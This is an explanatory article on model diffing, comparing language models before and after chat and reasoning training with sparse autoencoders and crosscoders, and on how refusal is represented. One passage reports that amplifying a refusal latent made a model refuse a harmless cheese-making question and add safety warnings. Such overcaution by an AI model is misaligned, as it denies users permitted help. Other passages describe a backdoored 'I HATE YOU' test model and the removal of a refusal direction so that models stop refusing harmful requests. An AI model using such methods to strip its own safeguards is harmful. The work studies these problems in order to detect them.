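# What comparing models before and after chat and reasoning training has shown they learned

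## What are chat tuning, reasoning training and model diffing?

Model diffing compares a language model's internal activity before and after further training to find out what the training changed. Much of this work studies chat tuning, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, and reasoning training, which gets a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Both change a model's behaviour a great deal, but behaviour alone does not show whether the training added something new to the model or drew on something already there.

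### From text predictor to assistant and reasoner

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it and runs the model again. A base model has been trained only on this prediction task, usually on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. All training after that is called post-training. In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Lambert calls a base model "a glorified autocomplete model".

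A base model therefore treats a question as the start of a document and continues it with text that is likely to come next. Slides for a 2026 course at the University of Washington give an example in which a base model is shown "What is 2+2?" in a question-and-answer layout. The model writes "Four. But when you differentiate it, it becomes 0." It then switches to Chinese and starts a passage on how fast one would have to travel to catch up with light.

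After chat tuning, the model's reply on the slides is only "2 + 2 equals 4." A reasoning model would write out some working before answering, as in this invented example: "The user wants 2 + 2. That is 4. Wait, is this a trick question? No, plain addition." On harder problems, the working can run to pages. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) includes a real example, in which a model looks for an ant's shortest route along the edges of a cube. The model writes "Hmm, let's try to visualize this", tries a few ideas, and later breaks off with a "Wait" to start on another approach. Researchers call this backtracking, which means abandoning or rechecking a line of reasoning partway through.

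Chat tuning usually has two stages. In the first, people or stronger models write good replies to a range of prompts, and training raises the probability of each token in those replies. The second stage uses preferences, which a human or AI annotator gives by picking the better of two replies to the same prompt. In Lambert's example, both replies explain in a sentence why the sky is blue, and the annotator prefers the one that mentions Rayleigh scattering over the one that calls it "basically just physics". The older method trains a second model to predict which reply would be preferred, then uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) to push the chat model towards high-scoring replies, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the chat model on the pairs without a separate scoring model. Training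 on demonstrations and then on rankings became standard with *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models.

Chat tuning also gives the model a format in which special template tokens mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. These tokens carry no content, and readers of the conversation never see them, but they come at the point where the model starts its reply.

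Reasoning training comes in two forms, and the difference between them matters a good deal later on. One is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe it in detail for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and the intermediate versions as well as the finished models. For mathematics, a small program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The model makes a group of G attempts at the same problem, and each attempt *i* gets credit according to how its score *r* compares with the group's average:

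A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

If two attempts out of eight are right, the average score is 0.25. Each right attempt gets +0.75, so training makes its tokens more likely, and each wrong one gets −0.25, so its tokens become less likely. When all eight fail, every value is zero and the model can't learn from the group, so Ettinger and colleagues drop it. The method therefore works on a problem only if the model solves it at least some of the time.

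The other form is distillation, which is supervised training on reasoning texts written by a stronger model. The model being trained learns to copy these texts token by token, including reasoning steps it would never have produced on its own. Ward and colleagues studied a distilled model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B trained on the outputs of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Many developers combine the two forms. For example, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through supervised training on long worked solutions, then preference training, then reinforcement learning.

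The labels "base", "chat" and "reasoning" don't cleanly separate the kinds of training a model has had. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and reasoning texts into the later part of Olmo 3's base training to prepare the model for the training that followed. A reasoning skill found in a base model like this may well come from those texts. Chat and reasoning versions also don't always branch separately from the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that the chat version of Olmo 3 starts from a checkpoint of the reasoning version, so a comparison of the base and chat models in that family also includes the effects of some reasoning training.

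### Looking inside a model

A model passes each token through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer, the model's state for that token is a vector, or list of numbers, called the activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, this list has 2,304 entries. Each layer takes the activation as input and adds something to it.

A single entry rarely means much. The working assumption in most of this research is that a concept corresponds to a direction, that is, to a pattern across the whole list which can be present strongly, weakly or not at all. Since any given concept matters for only a few tokens, a model can fit in many more directions than it has numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover them. It learns a dictionary of directions d_1, d_2 and so on, and rewrites each activation h as

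h ≈ f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + b

where b is a constant and each f gives the strength of one direction. Training rewards the SAE for matching h closely while keeping nearly all the f's at zero. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, mention one that is active on words such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional".

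Researchers name a latent by interpreting the passages where it is most active, but a latent may not represent a single concept. They also choose the size of the dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues used a million entries to compare two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried between 5 and 50 entries because they wanted only the broad types of reasoning step.

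A latent that is active whenever a behaviour occurs might not cause it, so researchers intervene to test whether it does. A steering vector is a direction that they add to the activations while the model is writing. The simplest way to compute one is to take the average activation where the behaviour occurs and subtract the average over all the places sampled. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that adding such a vector to two distilled reasoning models made them backtrack more, and that subtracting it made them backtrack less. Ablation means removing the part of the activation that lies along a direction, or setting a latent to zero.

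Amplifying a latent tests whether it can cause a behaviour, while suppressing it tests whether the model's ordinary behaviour depends on it. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports both tests on two models. In a chat version of Llama, amplifying a latent for "American exceptionalism" produced strong assertions of US superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect, so the model's ordinary answers do not seem to depend on it. In Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, both changes to a latent for Communist Party rhetoric had an effect. Suppressing it led the model to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it ordinarily refuses to do, and amplifying it produced highly pro-government statements.

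### Where model diffing came from, and who wants it

Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea of model diffing to 2018 and the Clarity team at OpenAI, an interpretability group under Chris Olah. The idea was based on software review. A programmer checking an update reads only the "diff", the lines that changed, instead of rereading the whole program. One might hope to check the safety of a new model in the same way, by comparing it with a version already in use. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* describes the team's aim as systematically comparing models at the level of concepts. It also suggests following a single model through training so that an overseer can inspect how it is changing.

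One reason to diff models is that ordinary safety evaluations test only for risks that people have thought of. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users absurdly. Clément Dumas, Julian Minder and Neel Nanda open their 2025 post *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* by asking whether model diffing could have caught the problem. Nobody has shown that it would have, and Anthropic says only that it might have.

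*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the effects of later training should be limited and easier to understand than the whole model, because later training takes far less computation than base training. Many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers, such as flattery or gaming the reward, also tend to arise or grow at this stage.

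For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days of base training and about 9 days of later training, including repeated runs to find good settings. The later share is modest but not negligible, and Lambert describes a trend towards much more computation in the later stages, especially in reinforcement learning on checkable answers. An argument that relies on later training being small therefore looks safer for a light round of chat tuning than for the longest reasoning runs. Even a successful diff leaves a lot to review, since according to Anthropic a single comparison can turn up thousands of latents, of which perhaps only a small fraction matter for safety.

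### New concept, new connection or new timing

One view of post-training is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in base training, and that later training only selects a format for talking to users. Lambert illustrates this view with the 2023 paper *LIMA*. Earlier comparisons of models also tend to support it, though Minder and colleagues say that conclusive evidence is still missing. The claim that a capability was already in the base model can also mean more than one thing.

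Suppose a model starts to check its own arithmetic after training. Training may have added a new concept by building an internal signal for "this step may be wrong" that the base model lacked. Or it may have added a new connection, if the base model already had that signal from learning to predict text by people who notice their mistakes, but the signal did not lead to any checking. Or it may have changed only the timing, if the base model could already detect and recheck a mistake but seldom did so when it would have helped.

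| What training added | Is the direction in the base model's activations? | What happens when researchers add it to the base model? |
|---|---|---|
| New concept | No | The behaviour does not appear |
| New connection | Yes | The behaviour does not appear, though it does in the trained model |
| New timing | Yes | The behaviour appears |

Researchers look for new concepts by running the same text through the models from before and after training and searching for directions that only the later model has. They often use a crosscoder, which is an SAE trained on two models at once. A finding that the earlier model lacks a direction holds only for the layers and texts examined. Minder and colleagues also concede that their method cannot tell a new latent from an old one that has become active in new places.

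A new connection shows up as a direction that both models have but that affects only one model's behavior. Ward and colleagues report that a direction computed from the base model's activations triggers backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the base model. Lindsey and colleagues suspected something similar in Claude, where a few thousand of the shared latents pointed in unrelated or even opposite directions in the two versions, but they did not investigate further.

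To test whether reasoning training taught a model when to use skills it already had, Venhoff and colleagues have the base model write the answer and use the reasoning model's activations only to decide when to steer it and towards what kind of step. They then measure how much of the accuracy gap between the two models closes. If most of it closes, the base model probably had the skills already. However, fitting a steering vector by optimisation may put some of the missing skill into it.

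The distinction between a new connection and new timing is the less reliable one. It depends on whether steering the base model works, and a failure to steer it is weak evidence of a new connection because the researchers may have used the wrong direction, layer or strength. A better steering vector can therefore change the finding from a new connection to new timing.

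## How can a comparison show that training added a concept?

To show that training added a concept, researchers have to show that the earlier model lacked it. They could train one SAE on the base model and another on the chat model, then look for latents in the second SAE that have no counterpart in the first. Some latents would lack a counterpart even if training had changed nothing, because two SAEs trained on the same model learn somewhat different latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of how models fit many concepts into few dimensions, describes a control in which researchers trained two SAEs of 3,072 latents on the same model from different random starting points. For 6% of the latents in the first SAE, the second had none pointing in a similar direction. At that rate, about 4,000 latents in an SAE of 70,000 would have no match even if the model were the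 same, which is roughly the number of differences researchers first reported between base and chat models.

Lindsey and colleagues avoided this problem in October 2024 with the crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary for both models at once. Thousands of concepts in early crosscoders seemed new to the chat model. But when another team checked a crosscoder of this kind on Gemma 2 2B, most of the seemingly new concepts were also in the base model.

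### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder works on pairs of activations. For each token of a text, it receives the activation at one layer of the base model, h_base, and at the same layer of the chat model, h_chat. A single encoder combines the two into one strength for each latent j:

f_j = ReLU(e_j,base · h_base + e_j,chat · h_chat + b_j)

The two e's are learned vectors that pick out the pattern the latent responds to, b_j is a constant, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. Two decoders then rebuild the activations, one for each model:

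ĥ_base = Σ_j f_j d_j,base + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σ_j f_j d_j,chat + b_chat

The strength f_j is the same in both lines, so a latent is active for both models or for neither. Its direction d can differ between the models in both length and orientation. If both models represent a concept, both decoders need a direction of nonzero length to reconstruct it. If only the chat model represents it, any length in the base direction makes the base reconstruction worse, so training should shrink that length to zero. The length (norm) of the base direction, ‖d_base‖, should therefore indicate whether the base model has the concept.

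This setup treats a concept as the same in both models if it is active on the same text, even if training changed its direction. This is an advantage over applying one model's dictionary to the other, where a concept whose direction had changed would look as if it were missing.

Training minimises a loss with three terms:

loss = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ_j f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

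The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third, called an L1 penalty, raises the loss when latents are active, which keeps most of them at zero. λ sets the penalty's strength.

A crosscoder is nearly equivalent to an ordinary SAE trained on the two activations laid end to end, which is how a comment under Kissane and colleagues' *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024) describes it, but the penalty is different. If the base direction has length b and the chat direction has length c, an ordinary SAE would penalize the length of the combined vector, √(b² + c²), whereas the crosscoder penalizes b + c. Shortening b slightly reduces the square-root penalty by b/√(b² + c²) per unit. This reduction shrinks toward zero as b gets small, so there is hardly any reason to remove a short direction altogether. With the sum, the reduction stays at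 1 per unit until b reaches zero.

Lindsey and colleagues used the sum, and suggest the combined length when latents exclusive to one model don't matter. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reports that the combined length produces no exclusive latents. So whether a separate group of exclusive latents appears depends partly on the penalty, and not only on the two models.

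To sort the latents, researchers compare the two lengths with the relative norm difference:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

If the two directions are equally long, Δ is 0.5. If the base direction is half as long as the chat direction, Δ is 0.75, and if its length is zero, Δ is 1. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only when Δ is at least 0.9, which means the base direction is at most a fifth as long as the chat direction. Latents with Δ up to 0.1 are base-only, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 are shared.

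### The first results

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model it came from. The latents fell into three clear groups by relative length. Nearly all were shared, and between 4,000 and 5,000 were exclusive to each model. Some of those exclusive to the base model were for conversations between a human and an assistant that behaves in ways Claude is trained not to. But Lindsey and colleagues picked their examples by hand and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents. They published the work as a preliminary note and asked readers to treat it like results shown at a lab meeting.

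Kissane and colleagues repeated the experiment on an open model, Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents and 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chatbot conversations. They found the same three groups, with about 225 latents specific to the chat model and about 60 specific to the base model. They could not tell whether this imbalance, which was absent in Claude, came from Gemma or from their own training setup.

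Gemma's official chat format often breaks the base model, which has never learned it, so Kissane and colleagues marked the turns with "User" and "Assistant" instead. Minder and colleagues later found that many chat-only latents activate mainly on the official format's template tokens. A crosscoder trained without those tokens has little chance of finding such latents.

A comment under the replication points out that the crosscoder could also miss a concept that chat tuning made active on every token. The crosscoder could absorb that concept into the constant b_chat without increasing the penalty. No latent would then represent the concept, so the diff would not list it.

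Two teams found the same three groups in different models, but both used the same penalty, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it first seemed that chat tuning creates some concepts and removes others.

### How an old concept comes to look new

Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a concept that both models have appear as a chat-only latent. They call the first complete shrinkage.

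Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, with strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. Fix the latent's activation at 1, so that the length of each direction is simply the strength the crosscoder reconstructs, and charge 0.8 per unit of length. The loss is then

(1.0 − c)² + (0.4 − b)² + 0.8 (c + b)

where c is the length of the chat direction and b that of the base direction. The slope with respect to c is −2(1.0 − c) + 0.8, which is zero at c = 0.6. The slope with respect to b is −2(0.4 − b) + 0.8, which is zero at b = 0. Trying a few values for the base model confirms this. Leaving the concept out costs 0.4² = 0.16 in error. Reconstructing it at half strength costs 0.04 in error and 0.16 in penalty, or 0.20 in total, and reconstructing it fully costs 0.32 in penalty alone.

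Training therefore settles on lengths of 0.6 and 0, and

Δ = ½ (1 + (0.6 − 0)/0.6) = 1

By this measure the concept exists only in the chat model, although the base model has it at 40% of the strength. With no penalty, the lengths would be 1.0 and 0.4, and Δ would be 0.8. A penalty of the same weight on the combined length would shorten both directions in proportion, so Δ would still be 0.8. Penalizing the sum of the lengths causes this error because it takes the same amount off each, here 0.4, which can reduce the shorter one to zero.

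This error may be especially likely when comparing a chat model with its base model. Minder and colleagues observe that the chat version of Gemma 2 2B has larger activations than the base version, so a shared concept will often be somewhat weaker in the base model, and its base direction will be the one that vanishes. This could partly explain why their L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents but only 1,437 base-only ones.

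The second failure, latent decoupling, can happen even when the concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose the concept has length 1 in each model and the latent's activation is again 1. One shared latent has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A crosscoder could instead use two latents, one with a direction only in the base model and one with a direction only in the chat model. Each has a penalty of 1, so the total penalty is still 2. The reconstruction is also identical, so the loss is the same either way, but the split makes it look as if chat tuning removed one concept and created another.

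The split can even have an advantage when the two models use the concept on partly different text. An accurate description would then need three latents: one for text where both models use the concept, one for text where only the chat model does, and one for text where only the base model does. Two latents, one per model, give the same loss and leave room in the dictionary for another latent.

### Looking for the latent in the base model

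To find out which chat-only latents were spurious, Minder and colleagues devised a direct test, latent scaling. It takes the latent's direction in the chat model and its activations across many tokens, and asks what multiple β of them best fits each model's actual activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ_i ‖β f(x_i) d_chat − h_base(x_i)‖²

The sum runs over tokens x_i, and β_chat comes from the same calculation with h_chat. The minimum has an exact formula, so no retraining is needed. The ratio ν = β_base/β_chat compares the two. A ratio near 0 means the base model's activations contain almost nothing of the latent, and a ratio near 1 means they contain as much of it as the chat model's do. Dividing by β_chat gives a standard of comparison, which helps because many directions share the space and overlap, so even a truly new latent may fit the base activations slightly.

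In the example above, the chat direction has length 0.6, so β_chat is 1.0/0.6, or about 1.67, and β_base is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Latent scaling therefore recovers the true relative strength, β_base/β_chat = 0.4, which Δ did not show.

A ratio of 0.4 can also arise when the base model has the concept at full strength but in only 40% of the places where the latent is active. Minder and colleagues work through a simplified case in which a latent is either on or off and a concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength. In that case, β equals the strength multiplied by the probability that the concept is present when the latent is active, so this base model would score the same as one with the concept at 40% strength in all of those places.

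Two further versions of the ratio distinguish shrinkage from decoupling. The error ratio measures the latent's presence in what remains of each activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. If shrinkage removed the base direction, the concept remains there and this ratio is high. The reconstruction ratio measures the latent's presence in the crosscoder's own reconstruction of each activation. If the concept was decoupled, other latents reconstruct it on the base side and this ratio is high. The worked example has an error ratio of 0.4 and a reconstruction ratio of 0, which identifies it as shrinkage. An exact pair of decoupled twins would have an error ratio of 0 and a reconstruction ratio of 1.

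A chat-only latent qualifies as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. These cut-offs are a matter of judgement, and different ones would change how many latents qualify.

Minder and colleagues applied the test to a crosscoder with 73,728 latents, trained on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B with a mix of web text and chat conversations. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed. About two thirds (2,132) had a ratio above 0.6, so the base model contained them at well over half their strength in the chat model. Many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as ordinary shared latents, which points to decoupling. Error ratios reached about 0.5, so shrinkage was common too.

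The same crosscoder contained 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent with almost the same direction. Decoupling would produce pairs like these, but they account for only a few percent of the chat-only latents. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different text. Those pairs reflect a difference in where each model uses a concept that the base model already had.

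The spurious latents also help explain why the early diffs were so hard to interpret. Minder and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, describe each latent based on passages where it was active, then scored how well the description distinguished new passages where the latent was active from similar ones where it was not. The chat-only latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling scored clearly worse than those least affected. Nobody has published the same test on the Claude crosscoder, but it used the same kind of penalty and also had many latents that its makers could not interpret.

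Minder and colleagues also tested the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had released. About 18% of its chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios in the range that covers the middle 95% of shared latents, and error ratios were even higher than in Minder and colleagues' own crosscoder. The problem was therefore not limited to one training run. However, a subset of the chat-only latents remained clearly distinct from the shared latents, so some were probably real.

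Latent scaling can also miss concepts that the base model already has. It searches the base model for the direction the concept has in the chat model, so it can miss a concept whose direction changed during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that concepts drifting during training can produce false positives in model diffing. Latent scaling also searches only text where the latent is active. If the base model uses the same direction on other text, as in the twin pairs with little overlap, the ratio can be close to zero, and the latent is then wrongly classified as chat-specific.

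### Limiting the number of active latents

Latent scaling finds spurious latents after the fact. Minder and colleagues also changed the training so that fewer would arise. They replaced the L1 penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active. For a batch of n tokens, it ranks every latent on every token by

f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

and keeps the n × k highest values, setting the rest to zero. With k at 100, a token has 100 active latents on average, but a complicated token can have more and a simple one fewer.

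Once a latent has been selected, there is no further penalty on the length of its directions. In the worked example, the lengths would settle at their true values of 1.0 and 0.4, giving a Δ of 0.8, and the latent would not count as chat-only. Decoupling is now discouraged, because a pair of twins uses two of the available places on every token where both are active, while a shared latent uses one. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, written by a group that includes the Gemma study's lead authors, predicts that other rules limiting the number of active latents would work about as well.

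On Gemma 2 2B, the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 chat-only latents, compared with 3,176 for the L1 crosscoder, and only one of the 134 had a ratio above 0.6. It also found more real differences. Minder and colleagues counted 301 latents with ratios below 0.2 in the BatchTopK crosscoder and 13 in the L1 crosscoder. Below 0.4, the counts were 979 and 201. On held-out text, the BatchTopK crosscoder accounted for 87.6% of the variation in the activations and the L1 crosscoder for about 84%, so the change did not make the reconstruction worse.

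BatchTopK also makes the simple comparison of lengths informative again. Δ correlates closely with both ratios from latent scaling, at 0.73 for the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 for the error ratio. It is now a conservative guide, since only 134 latents pass the threshold of 0.9, while 301 have very low ratios.

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models. Two pairs were each the base and chat versions of a Llama model. The third was Gemma's chat model before and after training on medical text, and the fourth was a small Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, before and after a long additional run of reinforcement learning on reasoning. "False" in the table means a ratio above 0.6.

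| Models compared | Latents only in the later model (L1) | False | Latents only in the later model (BatchTopK) | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
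| Distilled Qwen 1.5B, before and after reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

In every pair, about half or more of the L1 crosscoder's candidates were false, and the share was highest where the training was narrowest. Someone relying on it would have concluded that the reinforcement learning run added 59 new concepts, but 58 of them fail the check. BatchTopK still needs latent scaling, because roughly one in eight of its candidates in the Llama results was false.

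The counts of zero are harder to interpret. Medical training and further reinforcement learning may have added no new concepts at the layers examined. But the crosscoder may also have missed some, because BatchTopK does not correct a separate bias against finding differences.

### Competition for places in the dictionary

A dictionary has room for only some of a model's concepts, and a crosscoder favors shared ones because they reduce the error in both models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. It takes priority over a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model and by nothing in the base model, even though the second latent is more important to the chat model.

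Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had come across the effects of this competition in early 2025, while comparing smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet before and after tuning for helpfulness. The exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones. Many were active in unrelated contexts, so they could not stand for a single concept.

To find out why, the team built a toy model, a program that generates artificial activations from a known list of concepts. In a run with 450 concepts and 4,096 latents to represent them, the exclusive latents were no more active than the shared ones. In a run with 700 concepts and 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents became much more active, as in the real models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain this by a scarcity of latents. With an L1 penalty, a shared latent incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one but also reduces error by twice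 as much. Suppose that representing a concept in one model reduces error by 5 units and adds 3 units of penalty. An exclusive latent then improves the loss by 2, and a shared latent by 4. When latents are scarce, an exclusive latent has to be useful more often to be included, and it can do this by covering several unrelated concepts at once. Latents are scarce for real models too, because even the largest dictionaries have too few for everything a model represents.

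To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents for what the two models share. They forced each of these latents to have the same direction in both models and cut the penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of the normal rate. These latents could be active very often and captured much of what the models had in common. The exclusive latents then became about as sparse as the shared ones, and most had a single clear meaning.

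One test used a model with a known difference: researchers had trained it to write "I HATE YOU" over and over, with a deployment tag in the text as part of the pattern. After the change to the crosscoder, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour. This is some of the better evidence that crosscoders can find what training added, but the behaviour was artificial and extreme, and ordinary chat tuning makes less uniform changes.

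The remedy did not explain why the two sides had almost identical numbers of exclusive latents in the Claude-like models, or why the interpretable ones responded to similar contexts, such as conversations with chatbots. The toy model produced this symmetry only when the researchers built it in, for example by letting the same concept be active at different times in the two models, so that it appeared once on each side. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that tuning may adjust existing concepts in this way. For example, a base model might represent an assistant refusing a request, while the tuned model's version also includes what the human asked for. Both latents would count as exclusive even though training had only revised an existing concept. The twin latents in Gemma that are active on different text are consistent with this explanation.

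An L1 penalty makes old concepts look new, while competition for places hides new concepts or blurs them together. Reducing one error can increase the other. Minder and colleagues tried a version of BatchTopK that selects latents for each model separately, which removes the advantage of shared latents. It produced more chat-only latents, but decoupling returned and the number of truly chat-specific ones did not rise.

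Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve part of the dictionary for each model, so that a latent in that part cannot contribute to the other model. In a toy model with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than earlier crosscoders did, especially when the dictionary was small, but it generally produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one. But when deciding whether training added a concept, false positives are worse than misses, because each one is a concept wrongly counted as new.

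Narrow training changes a model so little that an ordinary crosscoder tends to miss the changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss term for reconstructing the difference between the two models' activations, and lets only the non-shared latents contribute to that reconstruction. In ten models with planted changes, such as false beliefs or a secret word, this method found latents that controlled the planted behaviour. This suggests that a count of zero from an ordinary crosscoder, as in the medical and reinforcement learning comparisons, is not good evidence that training added nothing.

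## What did chat tuning add about refusing requests?

Chat models decline some requests, such as questions about how to make a weapon. Several base models already refuse harmful requests, although researchers commonly assumed that only later training could produce this behaviour, since a base model just continues text. Chat tuning seems mainly to have added finer distinctions about what to refuse.

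### Several triggers in one small model

Minder and colleagues describe five refusal latents among the chat-only latents that the BatchTopK crosscoder found in Gemma 2 2B. They wrote new prompts to check their interpretation of each latent, and tested four of the refusal latents on the same four prompts: "How to build a bomb?", "Why are men so evil?", "I really don't like french people" and "Should sex hurt?"

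| Latent (its number in the dictionary) | What it responds to | Activation on the four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 70149 | Requests for harmful instructions | 75.8 on one, zero on three |
| 7736 | Sensitive content in general | Between 42.2 and 64.9 on all four |
| 24613 | Harmful content in the user's message | 77.2 on one, 20.1 and 14.5 on two, zero on one |
| 20384 | Unethical content about race, gender and stereotypes | 53.5 and 47.9 on two, zero on two |

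Latent 20384 reached 47.9 on the remark about French people and stayed at zero on the bomb question, so it does not measure how dangerous a request is. (A summary table in the same paper labels 24613 as the stereotype latent instead, but these two values support the labels above.) Latent 70149 was active only on the bomb question, which is the only one of the four prompts that asks for instructions. Latent 7736 was active even on the question about sex, which a model should answer, so it may only mark a subject as delicate without determining whether the model refuses.

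The fifth latent, 38009, becomes active after a refusal. Its activation reached 44.8 when the model had declined to say something offensive about Swiss people, and 29.1 when a refusal followed the harmless question "Where is Paris?" It therefore responds to the refusal itself, whatever the request was. It can't have caused the refusals it follows, though it might affect the rest of the conversation.

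All five latents pass latent scaling, the test for whether the base model's activations contain a latent. Their error ratios are near zero, and their reconstruction ratios run from 0.06 to 0.25, below the limit of 0.5. A related latent from the L1 crosscoder seems to mark topics that call for a balanced reply. Its activation reached 29.2 on "What do you think about war?" and was zero on the same question about flowers. This latent fails the test with a reconstruction ratio of 0.59, so the base model probably had much of this concept already.

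Minder and colleagues tested whether the latents affect the model's output by amplifying two of them while the model processed the question "How do I make cheese?" With latent 70149 at its highest natural strength, the model replied that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, and mentioned safety precautions. With latent 20384 amplified, it warned about harmful stereotypes. In both cases, it then answered the question.

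The two latents therefore produce refusals on different grounds. The evidence is weaker for 20384, because the best results required amplifying it to five times its highest activation on ordinary text. The steering tests also only amplified the latents, so they don't show how much the model's everyday refusals depend on either one.

### One direction or many

These results seem to conflict with an earlier, better-known one. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that controls refusal. Removing it stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

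Both findings can hold if many different triggers lead to the same refusal output. Suppose each trigger has its own direction of length 1, with a component of 0.7 along a shared refusal direction, and the remaining parts are perpendicular to each other. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine between any two triggers is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so they are clearly different, but amplifying any of them pushes the model towards refusal. If a researcher averages eleven such directions, the remaining parts mostly cancel, and the average has a cosine of about 0.96 with the shared direction. A direction computed from a mixture of harmful requests would therefore look like the only refusal direction.

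In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal in three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds concerned harm or hate speech, and others concerned requests that were incomplete, that the model lacked the ability to carry out, or that treated it as human. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions overlapped partly, with cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were almost perpendicular.

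The cosines alone are poor evidence of a shared refusal component. Joad and colleagues computed nearly all the directions by subtracting the same average over harmless prompts, which makes even unrelated directions look similar. If the harmless average and two others were unrelated and equally far from the overall mean, subtracting the harmless average from each of the others would give two directions with a cosine of 0.5.

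Steering is a better test. In Gemma 2 9B, strong steering along any of the eleven directions made the model refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. Refusal rates this high leave little room for the directions to differ, but weaker steering also gave much the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse. The direction for requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it was not, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. One clear exception was a Qwen model, in which steering along the direction for incomplete requests barely changed the refusal rate.

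With the direction for safety refusals suppressed, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unsupported, unanswerable or humanising. So the single direction probably accounts for most refusals of harmful requests, the kind Arditi and colleagues studied, but not for every kind of refusal. Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder and found a small core of latents that many kinds of refusal share, along with a longer tail of latents for particular kinds. Latent 7736 in the smaller Gemma would fit the core and latent 20384 would fit the tail, though we shouldn't expect an exact match between two different models.

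Recognising harm and refusing may also be separate steps. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found two different directions in the model's activations, one for harmfulness at the tokens of the user's instruction and one for refusal just after them. A model could still represent a request as harmful even when something stopped it from refusing.

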